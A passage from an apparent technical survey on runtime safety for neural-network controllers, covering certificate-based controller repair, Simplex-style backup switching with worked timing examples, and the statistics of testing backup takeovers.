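| Training data added | Time spent safe | Time the condition on dB/dt holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 45.38% |
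| Unsafe states only | 96.61% | – |
| States flagged by CertPM | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| States flagged by PredPM, best thresholds for each column | 99.09% | 91.67% |

CertPM did better with 548 flagged states than the monitor that flagged only unsafe states did with 878. States where the certificate fails seem to be more informative than states that are already unsafe. With the repaired controller, the drone was still unsafe for about one second of a two-minute flight, and the certificate condition still failed about 9 percent of the time, so the certificate does not prove safety. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee that a repair improves the controller, although they never saw one make it worse. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90 percent of the time.

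Cao and colleagues combined an alarm, an emergency stop and a repair method in a system for a robot arm. A large pretrained network controlled the arm from camera images and instructions. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They ran three tasks with six faults, such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand. When the alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

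| | Unsafe runs, of 180 | Completed tasks, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 83 | 12 |
| With emergency stop | 19 | 10 |
| After repair | 1 | 101 |

Some of the 19 remaining failures happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. To get warnings early, Cao and colleagues had lowered the alarm threshold at the start of each run. This raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 percent of runs, though no fault-free run triggered an alarm. With the ordinary threshold, 40 runs were unsafe instead of 19. The repair result is harder to interpret because Cao and colleagues tested the repaired network on the same faults and from the same starting positions as before.

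When the change is a new obstacle, repairing the certificate near it may be enough. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside, they first refit only the last layer of the certificate network by solving a linear program. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both networks within the box. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system can cross the edge of the box.

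Local repair worked for all five obstacles in each of four small benchmarks and reduced the original reward by 16.2 percent on average. Retraining everything succeeded in only three cases, and local repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast in those. Most repairs after the first took between 10 and 90 seconds, but the first one for a pendulum took over 15 minutes. Unlike the statistical repairs, a successful local repair comes with a proof. However, the method needs valid Lipschitz constants and has to evaluate the dynamics at any chosen state, so it doesn't suit a car with unknown tyres.

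These repairs are all too slow to save the run that triggered the alarm, and the team must retest each repaired controller.

### What a warning is worth

A warning prevents a violation only if something takes over in time. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides into a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller to use. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system follows this pattern. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

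*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires the backup to start before the system leaves the region from which the backup can keep it safe. The deadline for switching therefore comes before the violation itself. In the first example, the car is 1.7 m from the boundary, and the exact parabola gives a closing speed of 2.5 m/s. Suppose the backup reduces that speed by 5 m/s every second. If it acts at once, the car needs 0.625 m to stop and ends 1.075 m from the boundary. If it acts 0.1 s later, the car is 1.4 m from the boundary and closing at 3.5 m/s. It then needs 1.225 m to stop and ends 0.175 m from the boundary, which breaks the rule.

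The backup must act within about 0.07 s of the third reading, although the violation is 0.3 s away. The monitor's alarm was correct, but it comes too late if sensing, computing and braking together take 0.1 s. The team should therefore set the look-ahead from the backup's stopping time and the worst-case delay, not the average delay. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a method for choosing among several backup controllers took 0.028 ms on average but 4.13 ms in the worst case. Both fit easily into that system's 50 ms control period, but the worst case was almost 150 times the average.

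The backup controller must also keep the system safe. Stopping is safe for a robot arm with brakes, but not for an aircraft, and perhaps not for a car with another car close behind. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that designers don't have to prove the backup safe in advance if the system checks the backup's proposals during operation. In designs of this kind, the system can always fall back on the last backup trajectory that passed the check. Neural networks can therefore serve as backups, and in the study they provably prevented collisions among F-16s despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. However, checking a future trajectory requires a model of the aircraft, so only the controllers are black boxes.

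Without such a model, the team has to test the backup. Suppose the network alone would fail in 1 percent of runs, the monitor warns in time in 99 percent of those, and the backup succeeds in 90 percent of the takeovers. About 0.11 percent of runs then fail, and a perfect monitor would lower this only to 0.10 percent. If false alarms also interrupt 20 percent of the runs that would have been safe, and the backup fails in 1 percent of those, the overall failure rate rises from 0.11 to about 0.31 percent.

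The most direct evidence comes from running the complete system, with the monitor and backup switched on, and counting failed runs. This gives a valid upper limit on the system's failure rate without assuming anything about the monitor's accuracy. But if only 1 percent of runs lead to a takeover, 3,000 runs contain about 30 takeovers, and even if the backup succeeds in all 30, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Testers can learn more about the backup by collecting states in which the monitor raised an alarm and starting separate tests from them, at full speed and with the real delays. Showing at the same confidence that at most 1 percent of such takeovers fail requires 299 independent takeovers without a failure.
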